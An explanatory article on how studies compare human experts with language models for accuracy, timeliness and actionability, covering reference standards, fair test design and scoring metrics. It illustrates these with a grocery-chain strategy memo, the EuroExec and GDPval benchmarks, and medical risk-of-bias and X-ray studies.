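# Human experts and language models compared on accuracy and speed in expert judgement tasks

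## What is being compared when an expert and a language model do the same task?

Researchers compare human experts with language models by giving both the same professional task, scoring their answers and recording how long each took. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to follow instructions. A person can give it a file and a question in ordinary words and get a written answer. Hospitals, banks and government offices employ many people to write such answers, and the comparisons give those employers some evidence on whether a model could do part of the work.

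For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) collected 413 business questions that 47 practitioners drew from cases they had worked on. In one, the chief executive of a German grocery chain needs a one-page memo to the supervisory board that recommends one of the strategy team's three plans. The chain has annual revenue of €12 billion, and its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) is 6% of revenue. Its debt is 3.5 times EBITDA and may not go above 4 times. The board wants a 7% margin and 20% more revenue within five years. The chain could open 300 stores in northern Italy at €4 million each, plus €250 million for a distribution network. It could enter a joint venture with a regional Italian supermarket and convert 100 stores to a discount format at €1 million each. Or it could put 80% of its investment into automation, online ordering and better store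 formats in Germany, and test Italy with 40 leased shops.

Suppose a retail strategist and a language model each write the memo from the same page of facts. The strategist takes six hours and the model two minutes, and the board wants to know which memo to rely on. In a head-to-head comparison, experts and a model do the same tasks, and researchers score both by the same method. Arnal and colleagues ran one on 33 of their questions. The practitioner who had set each question wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blind alongside answers from six models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a project of the AI company OpenAI, compared experts and models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. People from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the pieces of work.

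### What makes it an expert judgement task

Part of the grocer's problem is arithmetic. Six per cent of €12 billion is €720 million, so the debt is €2.52 billion and the ceiling allows another €360 million. The 300 Italian stores and their distribution network would cost €1.45 billion. The chain cannot borrow that much on today's earnings, and any careful reader of the file would see this.

The file isn't enough to work out the rest, such as how quickly Italian shoppers would take to a new discounter, whether the joint-venture partner would prove reliable, or how German unions would react to automation. A good strategist has seen similar expansions go well and badly, and weighs what she knows against what the file leaves out. An expert judgement task is one whose answer depends on this kind of trained weighing of incomplete evidence. Diagnoses, risk ratings and recommendations all qualify.

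An expert judgement task is open-ended. Such work has no single perfect answer, as Arnal and colleagues put it, but it does have a professional standard, and practitioners can recognise when an answer meets it. An examination question with an answer key does not qualify, even if it is very hard, because the examiner fixed the right answer beforehand and checking a candidate's answer takes no expertise. Patwardhan and colleagues contrast their tasks with benchmarks in the style of an academic test. They took the tasks from professionals' actual work, and their graders often weigh structure, style and relevance as well as correctness.

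Routine clerical work also differs from judgement in that following a rule to the end gives the answer. If two clerks enter the same invoice differently, one of them has made a mistake. It is much less clear that either of two strategists is wrong when they recommend different plans to the grocer.

*Noise*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), points out that organisations expect consistency from their credit appraisers, emergency physicians and insurance underwriters. It describes a longtime customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same application file to two offices. Both offices had the same guidelines, but their quotes were very different, and the customer took the business to a competitor. Such variation also complicates comparisons between experts and language models, because a different expert might have done the same task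 better or worse.

### What counts as the right answer

To score either memo, a researcher needs a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the right answer. In medicine, the term means the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) define it this way in *STARD 2015*, their reporting rules for studies of diagnostic tests, and reserve "gold standard" for a method free of error. (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) have since adapted the rules to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.) Bossuyt and colleagues also warn that a test's measured accuracy can change when researchers define the reference standard differently. This is also true of memos, and the effect is probably larger. Three kinds of standard are common, and "accurate" means something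 different under each.

**A later outcome** can be the standard, so that an answer is accurate if events bear it out. A prognosis, for example, can be checked against whether the patient fell ill. Because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, every specialist can turn out to be wrong and a model can do better than all of them. This standard works well for forecasts but badly for recommendations. If the grocer's board picks the German plan, nobody will see what 300 Italian stores would have earned. The German plan may also miss the 7% target because of a recession that no memo writer could have foreseen.

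Most medical conditions have no single error-free test, so researchers sometimes use the consensus of an expert panel as the correct answer. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) describes how a group of experts, often only two or three, settles each patient's final diagnosis from all the relevant data. Some panels also see what happened to the patient afterwards, so they know more than a doctor could have known on the day. Specialists and models are then scored on whether they agree with the panel. The panel's diagnosis counts as correct by definition, so a model that noticed something every member had overlooked would lose marks for it. The panel's mistakes affect everyone's score, and Bertens and colleagues caution that they can seriously bias a study's results.

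**A professional standard.** For the grocer, Arnal and colleagues used a checklist rather than an outcome or a panel. The practitioner who set the question listed eight things that a good memo would do. It should make a clear recommendation and give a reason or two for rejecting the other plans. It should also estimate what Italy would add to revenue and EBITDA after five years, deal with the political risk of job cuts, and compare the chosen plan with staying out of Italy. The checklist doesn't name the right plan, so two memos that recommend opposite plans could both score eight out of eight. Accuracy in this sense means how fully an answer does what practitioners expect of a sound one.

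Patwardhan and colleagues also rely on a professional standard, but their main measure needs no written list. Their graders choose the better of two pieces of work, so the model is compared with whatever the human professional handed in. A model that wins has beaten that piece of work, which may have been excellent or only adequate.

A memo that passes by one standard can fail by another. A memo in favour of the joint venture might cover all eight points and still contradict a panel that prefers the German plan. If the board rejected the venture, there would be no outcome to check the memo against. So the claim that "the model was as accurate as the specialists" is incomplete unless it specifies the standard.

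### Two judges, two measures

Once each memo has a score and a time, only a few results are possible. The figures below are invented, and accuracy is scored out of eight on the grocer's checklist.

| Result | Strategist | Model | Memo to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better on both | 5 points, 6 hours | 7 points, 2 minutes | The model's |
| They tie on accuracy | 6 points, 6 hours | 6 points, 2 minutes | The model's |
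| They tie on time | 7 points, 1 hour | 5 points, 1 hour | The strategist's |
| Each is better on one | 7 points, 6 hours | 5 points, 2 minutes | Depends on the decision |

In the first three rows, the board gives up neither speed nor accuracy by taking the better memo. Only the last row forces it to choose between them. A model usually writes a page in minutes, so the strategist will seldom be faster, and in practice whether the board faces that choice depends almost entirely on whether her memo scores higher. If it doesn't, the board has no such choice to make, though there may be other reasons to want a person's name on the memo.

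A small study may report a tie because it had too few tasks to detect a difference. A model can also score higher than experts on average over many tasks even if its advice would have been disastrous in a few of them.

When the question in the last row does come up, the scores are not enough to answer it. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* separates accuracy (whether a choice was right) from performance (what the choice earned). A quick error can be the better option if little is lost and the time saved goes to a decision with more at stake. Losing two points is tolerable on a memo about shelf layouts but may not be on a €1.45 billion expansion.

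### Two meanings of "trade-off"

People often call that last row a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but psychologists use the phrase for one judge who loses accuracy by hurrying. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, calls this a seemingly inescapable property of choice, found in insects, rodents and primates. Information takes time to gather, as *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains, so a judge who answers sooner has less of it and makes more errors. A strategist with one hour instead of six would leave a figure unchecked or skip the comparison of labour costs. Plotting her score against the time allowed would give her speed-accuracy curve.

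The table's last row compares two judges but doesn't show either judge's speed-accuracy curve. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, van der Linden (2009) calls the trade-off between speed and accuracy in test takers "entirely a within-person phenomenon". The only way to demonstrate it is to make one person speed up or slow down and measure how their success rate changes. Comparing different people can't demonstrate it, because quick answers will tend to be right more often than slow ones if the abler people work faster, and less often if they work more slowly. Neither pattern shows how accurate any one person would be in a hurry.

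A gap between a model's score and an expert's does not show how time affects either score. If a model scores five points in two minutes and a strategist scores seven in six hours, the model did not necessarily lose two points by being quick. It might still score five if given six hours. Nor would the strategist necessarily score five in two minutes, since she could barely read the file in that time.

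Van der Linden also distinguishes time from speed. Someone who takes 13 seconds over a long sum may be working faster than someone who takes 9 seconds over a short one, because the long sum requires more labour. He writes this as *t = β/τ*, where *t* is the time taken, *β* the amount of labour the task requires and *τ* the speed of the person doing it. If both judges do the same task, *β* cancels out, and six hours against two minutes becomes a 180-fold difference in speed. This assumes that the file requires the same amount of labour from a person as from a program, which is doubtful, so it is safer to report the times themselves.

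Most published comparisons of experts with models measure the difference between two judges by collecting an answer and a time from each. Making every expert repeat comparable tasks under several time limits would cost much more. Models are cheaper to experiment on, and Patwardhan and colleagues made both kinds of measurement. They compared professionals with models on quality and time, and separately ran two models at low, medium and high "reasoning effort", a setting for how much work a model does on a problem before it answers. The second experiment concerns hurrying in van der Linden's sense, but in a model rather than a person.

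### Timeliness and actionability

A decision-maker wants a memo to be timely as well as correct, meaning that it arrives while it can still affect the decision. Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, observe that accurate decisions are ineffective if they take too long. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) makes timeliness a separate requirement in *ICD 203*, its directive on intelligence analysis, which says that analysis must reach its customers in time for them to act on it. ODNI set these standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023.

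A faster answer is more timely than a slower one only when the slower one would miss the decision's deadline. If the grocer's board meets on Thursday, a memo that took an expert six hours on Monday is as timely as one that took a model two minutes. If the board meets in an hour, only the model's memo would be ready in time.

Actionability is the extent to which an answer tells its user what to do next, in steps concrete enough to carry out. The graders for Arnal and colleagues looked for realistic plans with a sequence of actions, specific values, dates and tools. In *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), medical experts assessed recommendations that a computer system had drawn from research literature, and judged whether a clinician could translate them into concrete clinical actions. A memo may correctly advise the grocer to put Germany first but still give the board nothing to approve,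 because it lacks a budget, pilot sites and a date for reviewing the Italian test. Actionability is no substitute for accuracy, because a wrong plan with a budget and a timetable is easier to carry out than a vague one and so can do more damage.

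## How is a fair comparison between experts and a model set up?

Suppose the strategist's memo to the grocer scores seven out of eight and the model's scores five. She may be better at the work, but she could also have scored higher because she had the chain's old board papers, because she helped write the checklist, or because the researcher picked a question that models tend to get wrong. To treat the scores as a measure of ability, researchers have to rule out other explanations like these, usually by giving both sides equivalent conditions.

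Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes the argument for this from developmental psychology, which separates what a creature knows (its competence) from what it does when tested (its performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so the dropping probably comes from poor motor control. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Researchers taught sign language to the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking English. He never acquired the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the capacity for language.

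Firestone suggests making comparisons between people and machines fairer by putting human limits on the machine, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, some image-recognition programs label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which nobody looking at them would say unprompted, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, the people's choices matched the programs' more often than chance would predict.

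Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to consider how people and programs differ before designing the task, give both the same items, and follow the ordinary practice of experimental psychology, including running a pilot study and reporting times as well as accuracy. In their demonstration, 134 people and an image classifier learned to sort computer-generated objects into classes. The objects were meaningless so that nobody could draw on past experience, and people saw blurred reminders of the classes so that the task would not become a memory test.

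Their first precaution does not suit expert judgement tasks. The grocer would be paying the strategist for past experience, so a comparison that removed it would not help the board. Which conditions count as equivalent therefore depends on the question. If the board wants to know whose memo to rely on, the strategist and the model should each have what they would have at work, which for the model might include web search and the company's files. A researcher who wants to know which of them reasons better from given facts should give both the same page and nothing else.

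### Where the tasks come from

Published cases and old examination questions favour the model, because the developer may have trained it on them. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) raised this concern in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, which compared ChatGPT with human reviewers. The task was to judge whether a trial's design was likely to have distorted its result, and to rate this "risk of bias" as low, unclear or high. The human ratings came from systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the trials of a treatment, published by Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough reviews. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on those reviews, ChatGPT could have repeated the ratings from memory.

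Taking most of the tasks from one source can also bias a comparison. Rose and colleagues drew 100 Cochrane reviews at random and took one trial from each. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* compared the same kind of judgement, but 60 of its 84 trials came from a single Cochrane review of exercise for people with Parkinson's disease. Any peculiarity in how ChatGPT handles exercise trials, or in how that one team of reviewers rated them, would be repeated across those 60 trials, though it is hard to say in advance which side this favours.

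Researchers can also filter the tasks by difficulty for a model, which clearly biases the comparison against the model. EuroExec, the source of the grocer's question, uses a filter that Arnal and colleagues call a Difficulty Gate. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered each draft question, and a Google model marked the answer against the checklist. If Haiku met more than 60% of the checklist on average over five runs, the practitioner had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Practitioners needed about 30 attempts on average to reach a version that passed.

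One of the rejected drafts concerns a software company that can launch in only one European country, while its board, finance chief and sales team each want a different one. Executives face decisions like this, but the draft failed because Haiku met 96% of the checklist. Leaving out such cases makes models look worse than they would over a manager's ordinary working week. Nobody removed the questions that experts found easy, so the filter favours the experts.

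### Who counts as an expert, and how many take part

McCullum, Agassi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans*, searched the medical literature and found 1,567 studies that compared language models with human experts. They drew 100 at random and kept the 59 that fit their criteria. Half of the 59 used two experts or fewer, and nearly 80% used fewer than ten. The "experts" were physicians in 59% of the studies, residents (who are still in specialist training) in 12%, and medical students in 3%. Another 10% compared the model with the average score of people who had taken an examination.

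Comparing a model with weak experts makes the model look better. A model that outscores medical students may still be well short of a consultant, and readers can't tell which group it beat from a headline about "human experts". Testing only a few experts mostly adds noise, and it is easy to underestimate how much. Suppose strategists' long-run scores on checklists like the grocer's have a standard deviation of one point. The average of two strategists picked at random will then typically miss the profession's true average by about 0.7 points (1/√2), and the average of ten by about 0.3. Asking more questions does not reduce this error, because it only measures the same strategists more precisely.

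The problem extends beyond medicine. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory and AI evaluation research to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines, the human scores that researchers compare with a model's. They condensed the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly. This weakens many claims of "super-human" performance, though it doesn't show that they are false.

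*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It draws on work by Wei and colleagues, who identified faults such as samples that are too small, claims of scoring "above human average" that don't define the humans' expertise, and tests that researchers shorten for people to save money. The standard requires a report to give the number of participants and their qualifications. To earn full marks, the report must also describe how the researchers recruited them. Recruitment matters because participants who all come from one research group, for instance, may share the same habits and gaps in knowledge.

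Cowley and colleagues add that the participants should not be members of the research team, who may have fixed ideas about how to do the task. Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 outside practitioners through CV screening and interviews, and paid them at rates based on early-career professional salaries. This group is large by the standards of the medical literature, but most of its work was setting questions and grading, and no question has more than one expert answer.

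### Information, tools and time

Human reviewers who rate a trial's risk of bias can read the full report, the trial's protocol and any supplementary files, and can write to the investigators. Rose and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the methods section because, when they planned the study, the program could handle only about 3,000 words at a time. OpenAI later raised the limit, but they kept to their plan. In their study protocol, *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias* (2025), they acknowledge that the human reviewers would have more information, and give this as one reason to treat their figures as lower bounds on the agreement a model could reach.

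Arnal and colleagues tested the models without web search, files or other tools. Each question was meant to contain everything needed to answer it, so this restriction matters less than it otherwise would. The models still couldn't look up a regulation or run a calculation in a spreadsheet, and Arnal and colleagues do not record whether the experts could do either.

A model looks better by comparison when the experts lack time or motivation. An expert who answers for a flat fee at the end of a shift will probably do worse than one who has a client waiting. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how much time participants had, how much they spent on a typical question, what resources they could use and what incentive they had to do well.

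Neither study reports how long its experts took to do the task. Arnal and colleagues estimate that grading all six models' answers took about five hours per question, and more than 4,000 hours in total, but do not report how long any expert took to write an answer. So EuroExec can't show how much faster the models were, or whether experts who took longer did better. Rose and colleagues mention that ChatGPT needed a few seconds per trial but give no time for the human reviewers.

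### How the model is prompted and run

The wording of the prompt, the settings and the number of attempts can all change a model's score considerably. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which single techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A careless prompt therefore favours the experts. Arnal and colleagues sent each question once, with no further instructions and with the provider's default settings. This is a fair match for how a busy manager would use a model, but probably not for how a firm would use one after spending a month setting it up for the job.

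Choosing a prompt by its score on the test questions can favour the model. If researchers try twenty prompts and report the best score, they have fitted the prompt to those questions, and the score will probably fall on new ones. To avoid this, Rose and colleagues used 25 of their 100 trials to develop a prompt and the other 75 only to test it. They tried transcribing the official flow diagrams, uploading the guidance, and having ChatGPT write its own instructions. In general the simpler prompts did better. The best prompt agreed with the human reviewers on 10 of the 25 development trials.

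Having a model generate five answers and keeping the highest-scoring one is a legitimate way to find out what it could do at its best. It is a poor match for an expert who submits one memo, unless someone at the grocer's can pick the best of the five without the checklist.

The result also depends on which model is tested. Developers had already discontinued 54% of the models compared with experts in the studies that McCullum and colleagues reviewed. One paper on OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 1 October 2024, and OpenAI replaced the model on 17 December. Since newer models are usually stronger, an old comparison tends to overstate how well experts do against current models. McCullum and colleagues conclude that researchers should mostly stop comparing models with experts and instead study how clinicians and models work together. A less drastic remedy is to rerun the same tasks on each new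 model. This takes little work if the answers can be checked against a later outcome or a fixed answer. Open-ended answers take more work because the same experts would have to come back and grade them, as Arnal and colleagues point out about their own benchmark.

### Who writes the reference standard

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance*, compared risk-of-bias ratings of 50 trials by the original systematic reviews' authors, a new panel of human reviewers who could not see the other ratings, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-o3. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The median kappa was 0.33 between the model and the panel, and 0.14 between the model and the original authors. The model's ratings were the same in both comparisons, so a reader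 could form quite different impressions of ChatGPT-o3 depending on which humans were treated as correct.

The most serious conflict of interest arises when the people who write the grading standard are also graded by it. In EuroExec, each expert answer came from the practitioner who had written the checklist and so knew every point that would earn a mark. The models lacked this information because an automatic check rejected any question whose wording gave away checklist items.

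For full marks, for example, the grocer's one-page memo must break down capital spending by component for each of the five years and compare the group's labour costs with and without Italy. Arnal and colleagues print one model's memo, which works out the debt limit, gives reasons for rejecting two plans and recommends the German one. The two graders gave it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. A good strategist who had never seen the checklist might also have left the five-year spending breakdown out of a one-page memo.

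### How much of EuroExec's gap survives

Arnal and colleagues' main result is that the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions and the experts solved 92.4%. An answer solves a question if it meets at least 60% of the checklist and averages at least 3 out of 5 on a rubric of qualities, such as reasoning, that graders score for every question. These percentages come from different sets of questions, since the models answered all 413 and the experts answered 33. The table gives the models' results on both sets.

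| Answers by | Solved, all 413 | Solved, the 33 | Checklist met, the 33 | Rubric score, the 33 | Ranked first, the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | not tested | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 74.2% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 | 4.5% |
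| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 | 1.5% |

On the same 33 questions, the experts scored 53 points higher than Fable 5, a wider gap than the 35.5 points in the main result. Two graders marked each answer, so each percentage is out of 66 gradings. The experts passed 61 and Fable 5 passed 26. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. All six models did worse on the 33 questions than on the full set, which suggests that the 33 were harder for them. Arnal and colleagues do not explain how they chose these questions.

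The experts lead Fable 5 by only 0.29 points out of 5 on the rubric, where every model's average is above the pass mark of 3, but by 40 percentage points on the checklist. Their advantage therefore comes mainly from the checklist, which they wrote themselves. The checklist's 60% pass mark widens the gap further, because Fable 5's average is just below it, at 54.8%. A pass mark of 50% would have let more of Fable 5's answers through and could hardly have changed the experts' score. The Difficulty Gate used the same 60% threshold, so it selected questions on which at least one model usually scored below it.

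The rankings are better evidence for the experts. Graders ranked all seven answers by preference, and they put the expert's first in 49 of 66 gradings and Fable 5's first in 6. The rankings don't depend on the pass mark or count checklist points, although the graders had the checklist and may have relied on it. Writing with the checklist in mind could also have made an answer better in ways any reader would notice.

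All five authors work for Sovrano AI, an AI company, and they mention no analysis plan fixed in advance. These are reasons to examine their choices closely, such as the gate and the pass mark, but not to dismiss the result, just as OpenAI's involvement in GDPval is no reason to dismiss that study.

EuroExec supports a narrower conclusion than the contrast between 56.9% and 92.4% suggests. On business questions selected because a language model did badly on them, other practitioners usually preferred the question writer's own answer to a single unaided attempt by any of six models. The ranking of the models on the full set is also fairly secure, since they all faced the same 413 questions under the same conditions. The filter may have slightly disadvantaged Anthropic's models, because it removed questions that another Anthropic model could answer, but Fable 5 still came first. EuroExec does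 not show that models fail at 43% of executive work, or that a typical executive would score 92.4%. Estimating a typical executive's score would require practitioners who had not seen the checklists to answer the same questions.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who has seen the data can often find a prompt, a pass mark or a way of grouping the answers that favours the side they hoped would win, and readers of the finished paper cannot detect this. The remedy is to prespecify the study by publishing the questions, methods and planned analysis before collecting the results. *From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT*, a blog post about the Norwegian study, describes how other teams published comparisons on risk of bias while the Norwegian team was still following its protocol. Most of those teams had not prespecified anything. Some found excellent agreement between model and reviewers while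 others found the opposite, and the post suggests that methods changed after the fact may explain part of the difference.

The protocol fixed the main outcome as agreement on the overall rating, and set the sample at 75 trials on the assumption that ChatGPT would agree with the human reviewers about 75% of the time. It agreed on 38 of the 75, or 50.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39.3% to 62.0%. Two raters who handed out low, unclear and high ratings at random, in the proportions that the humans and ChatGPT actually used, would agree on 37.1%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

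κ = (0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) ≈ 0.22

ChatGPT did better than guessing but much worse than the team had assumed. Some of its errors were large. Of the 53 trials that the human reviewers had rated as high risk, it rated 28 as high risk and 12 as low risk. Agreement was much higher, at 78.7%, on the narrower question of whether the randomisation was sound. Rose and colleagues compare their main figure with earlier estimates of agreement between human reviewers, which run from 16% to 81%, a range so wide that almost any result would fall inside it.

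Prespecification left part of the study's design outdated. The team posted its protocol in September 2023 and published the results two years later, by which time the restriction to methods sections no longer reflected what ChatGPT could read. The blog post recommends that more journals offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the protocol quickly and the journal guarantees to publish the results whatever they are. This would shorten the delay, though probably not enough to keep pace with new models.

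Readers can check the study against its protocol. Rose and colleagues list several departures, such as having one person rather than two collect ChatGPT's ratings. Comparing the protocol with the prompt also shows different rules for the overall rating. Under the protocol, if a Cochrane review gave no overall rating, a trial with four or more "unclear" marks out of seven and no "high" ones counted as high risk. The prompt told ChatGPT to call the same trial unclear. ChatGPT and the Cochrane review could therefore agree on every detail of a trial and still count as disagreeing. This may have lowered agreement somewhat, but it probably had little effect on agreement beyond chance. When Rose and colleagues merged "unclear" and "high" into one category, which makes the mismatch irrelevant, kappa increased only from 0.215 to 0.223.

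## How are accuracy, timeliness and actionability measured?

Even a fair comparison may not produce a single winner, because a human expert can score higher on one measure of accuracy and the model on another. Timeliness also depends on what is timed. X-ray software can process an image in half a minute while the patient waits two days for the report. Actionability is harder still to measure, because reviewers' scores for it may reflect only their general opinion of an answer.

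### Questions with a right answer

The simplest measure of accuracy is the proportion of questions answered correctly, regardless of which questions were missed. This works well enough when "yes" and "no" are about equally common, but when one answer is rare, a nearly useless judge can score very highly.

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a trial of X-ray software called LungIMPACT at five NHS trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals. The software reads images and is not a language model, but the scoring works the same way for either. When the software and the radiologist's report disagreed about any finding, experts reviewed the X-ray, and their verdict served as the reference standard. One possible finding was a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs. These are the counts for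 the 28,261 X-rays with a disagreement of some kind:

| | Widening present | Widening absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software reported it | 73 | 667 |
| Software did not report it | 182 | 27,339 |

The software was right in 27,412 cases (97.0%). A program that never reported widening would have been right in 28,006 (99.1%).

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem by scoring the two columns separately. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the judge clears:

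sensitivity = 73 / (73 + 182) = 0.29

specificity = 27,339 / (27,339 + 667) = 0.98

The software missed seven in ten widened mediastinums. These rates describe X-rays that had caused a disagreement, and would probably be better across all X-rays. A study needs to report both sensitivity and specificity, because a judge can raise one and lower the other by reporting the condition more or less readily. For opacities, which are pale patches on the lung, the software had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of only 0.40. It was right 55% of the time, but it reported an opacity in 354 of the 387 cases that later turned out to be cancer.

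Some studies add precision, the share of positive reports that are right, which here is 73/740, or 0.10. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) ≈ 0.15

F1 excludes the 27,339 easy cases, so they can't inflate it. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) uses all four measures to compare people who searched medical notes for skin reactions to cancer drugs, with and without a language model's help. A specialist's reading of the notes was the reference standard.

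Forecasts need another kind of score because a forecaster can be right or wrong by degrees. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the strategist gives an 80% chance that the grocer's joint-venture partner will stay solvent and a 30% chance of a strike. The partner stays solvent and there is no strike, so she scores (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065. A model that gives 95% and 70% scores (0.0025 + 0.49)/2 ≈ 0.246. That is barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% both times, because squaring gives more weight to its large error on the strike.

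A forecast without a probability and a date can't be scored this way. PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards*, which set out what the British government expects of intelligence assessments, require analysts to give a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. A researcher would still have to turn a word like "likely" into a number, and two analysts may mean different numbers by it.

### Open-ended answers

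A memo has no answer key, so graders score its qualities, check it against a list, or compare it with another memo. A rubric score is usually the average of the scores for a fixed set of qualities. For the grocer's question, Arnal and colleagues report two graders' scores for one model's memo. The first and second graders gave it 5 and 3 for domain knowledge, 2 and 1 for reasoning, 5 and 2 for actionability, 5 and 2 for communication, and 4 and 1 for localisation (how well it fits local rules and customs). Their average scores were 4.2 and 1.8.

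Checklist fulfilment is the share of listed points that an answer covers, and Arnal and colleagues count a partly covered point as half. If a memo fully covers four of eight points, partly covers two and misses two, it scores (4 + 1)/8, or 62.5%. The grader who gave the grocer's memo 4.2 on the rubric gave it only 25% on the checklist. Both scores can be right, since a memo can read as competent, concrete work and still leave out most of what the question's author wanted.

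Win rates depend on who the opponents are and how ties are counted. In EuroExec, a model wins a question if a grader ranks its answer above all the others, so each of the six models would win about 17% of questions by chance. GDPval compares a model with one professional at a time, so a model of equal quality would win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. A 40% win rate is therefore well above chance in EuroExec, but in GDPval, with ties excluded, it means the model did worse than the professionals.

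The way ties are counted can change a win rate by several percentage points. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026), a study of software for questioning people during their daily lives, leaves ties out of the denominator. Experts reviewed 22 cases and expressed a preference in 20. If they had preferred the new system in 12 cases and the alternative in 8, the new system's win rate would be 60% with the two ties left out, 55% with ties counted as losses and 64% with ties counted as wins. Patwardhan and colleagues count wins and ties together in the 47.6% they report for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested, so the model beat the professionals less often than that.

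A pass mark can combine several scores, as EuroExec's "solve rate" does with thresholds of 3 out of 5 on the rubric and 60% of the checklist. This is easy to explain to a board, but it loses information, because an answer that meets 59% of the checklist and one that meets none of it both simply fail.

These measures can rank the same two judges differently. Suppose the strategist and a model answer three questions, each with an eight-point checklist, and every answer averages above 3 on the rubric.

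| | Strategist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 5 points | 8 points |
| Question 2 | 5 points | 8 points |
| Question 3 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Checklist fulfilment | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Questions won | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Questions solved | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The model leads on fulfilment and on wins, but the strategist has the higher solve rate because she never falls below the pass mark. A board should probably choose her unless it has someone who can catch a bad memo, in which case the model might be the better choice.

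EuroExec itself shows a milder reversal. Over all 413 questions, graders ranked Mistral Large's answer first slightly more often than GLM-5.2's (5.7% against 5.0%), but Mistral Large did worse on every other measure, including average rank. The win rate counts only first places, so coming last lowers it no more than coming second. The difference in win rate could be due to chance, and average rank is a better guide to which of the two models graders preferred.

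### How much harm the errors do

Two doctors each read 100 X-rays and make ten mistakes. One sends ten healthy people for a scan they don't need, and the other tells ten people with tumours that they are fine. Both are 90% accurate, but a hospital would not consider their mistakes equally serious.

One remedy is to weight each error by the harm it does. If a missed tumour is 50 times as bad as a needless scan, the first doctor's errors add up to 10 units of harm and the second doctor's to 500. Someone has to choose the figure of 50, and people will disagree about it. Counting all errors equally is also a choice, because it sets every weight to one.

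Weights of this kind are hard to apply to a memo, which can go wrong in many ways. Patwardhan and colleagues used a coarser method. They took tasks on which GPT-5's work was judged worse than the professional's and asked other experts from the same occupation how bad the model's work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the professional's was stronger. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

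In another 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's work was better. Excluding those, "bad" and "catastrophic" make up about 38% of the ratings that accepted the loss (29/77). GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, that is at most a little under 2% of everything it produced. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on the job, since a catastrophic error in a drug prescription does far more harm than one in a slide deck.

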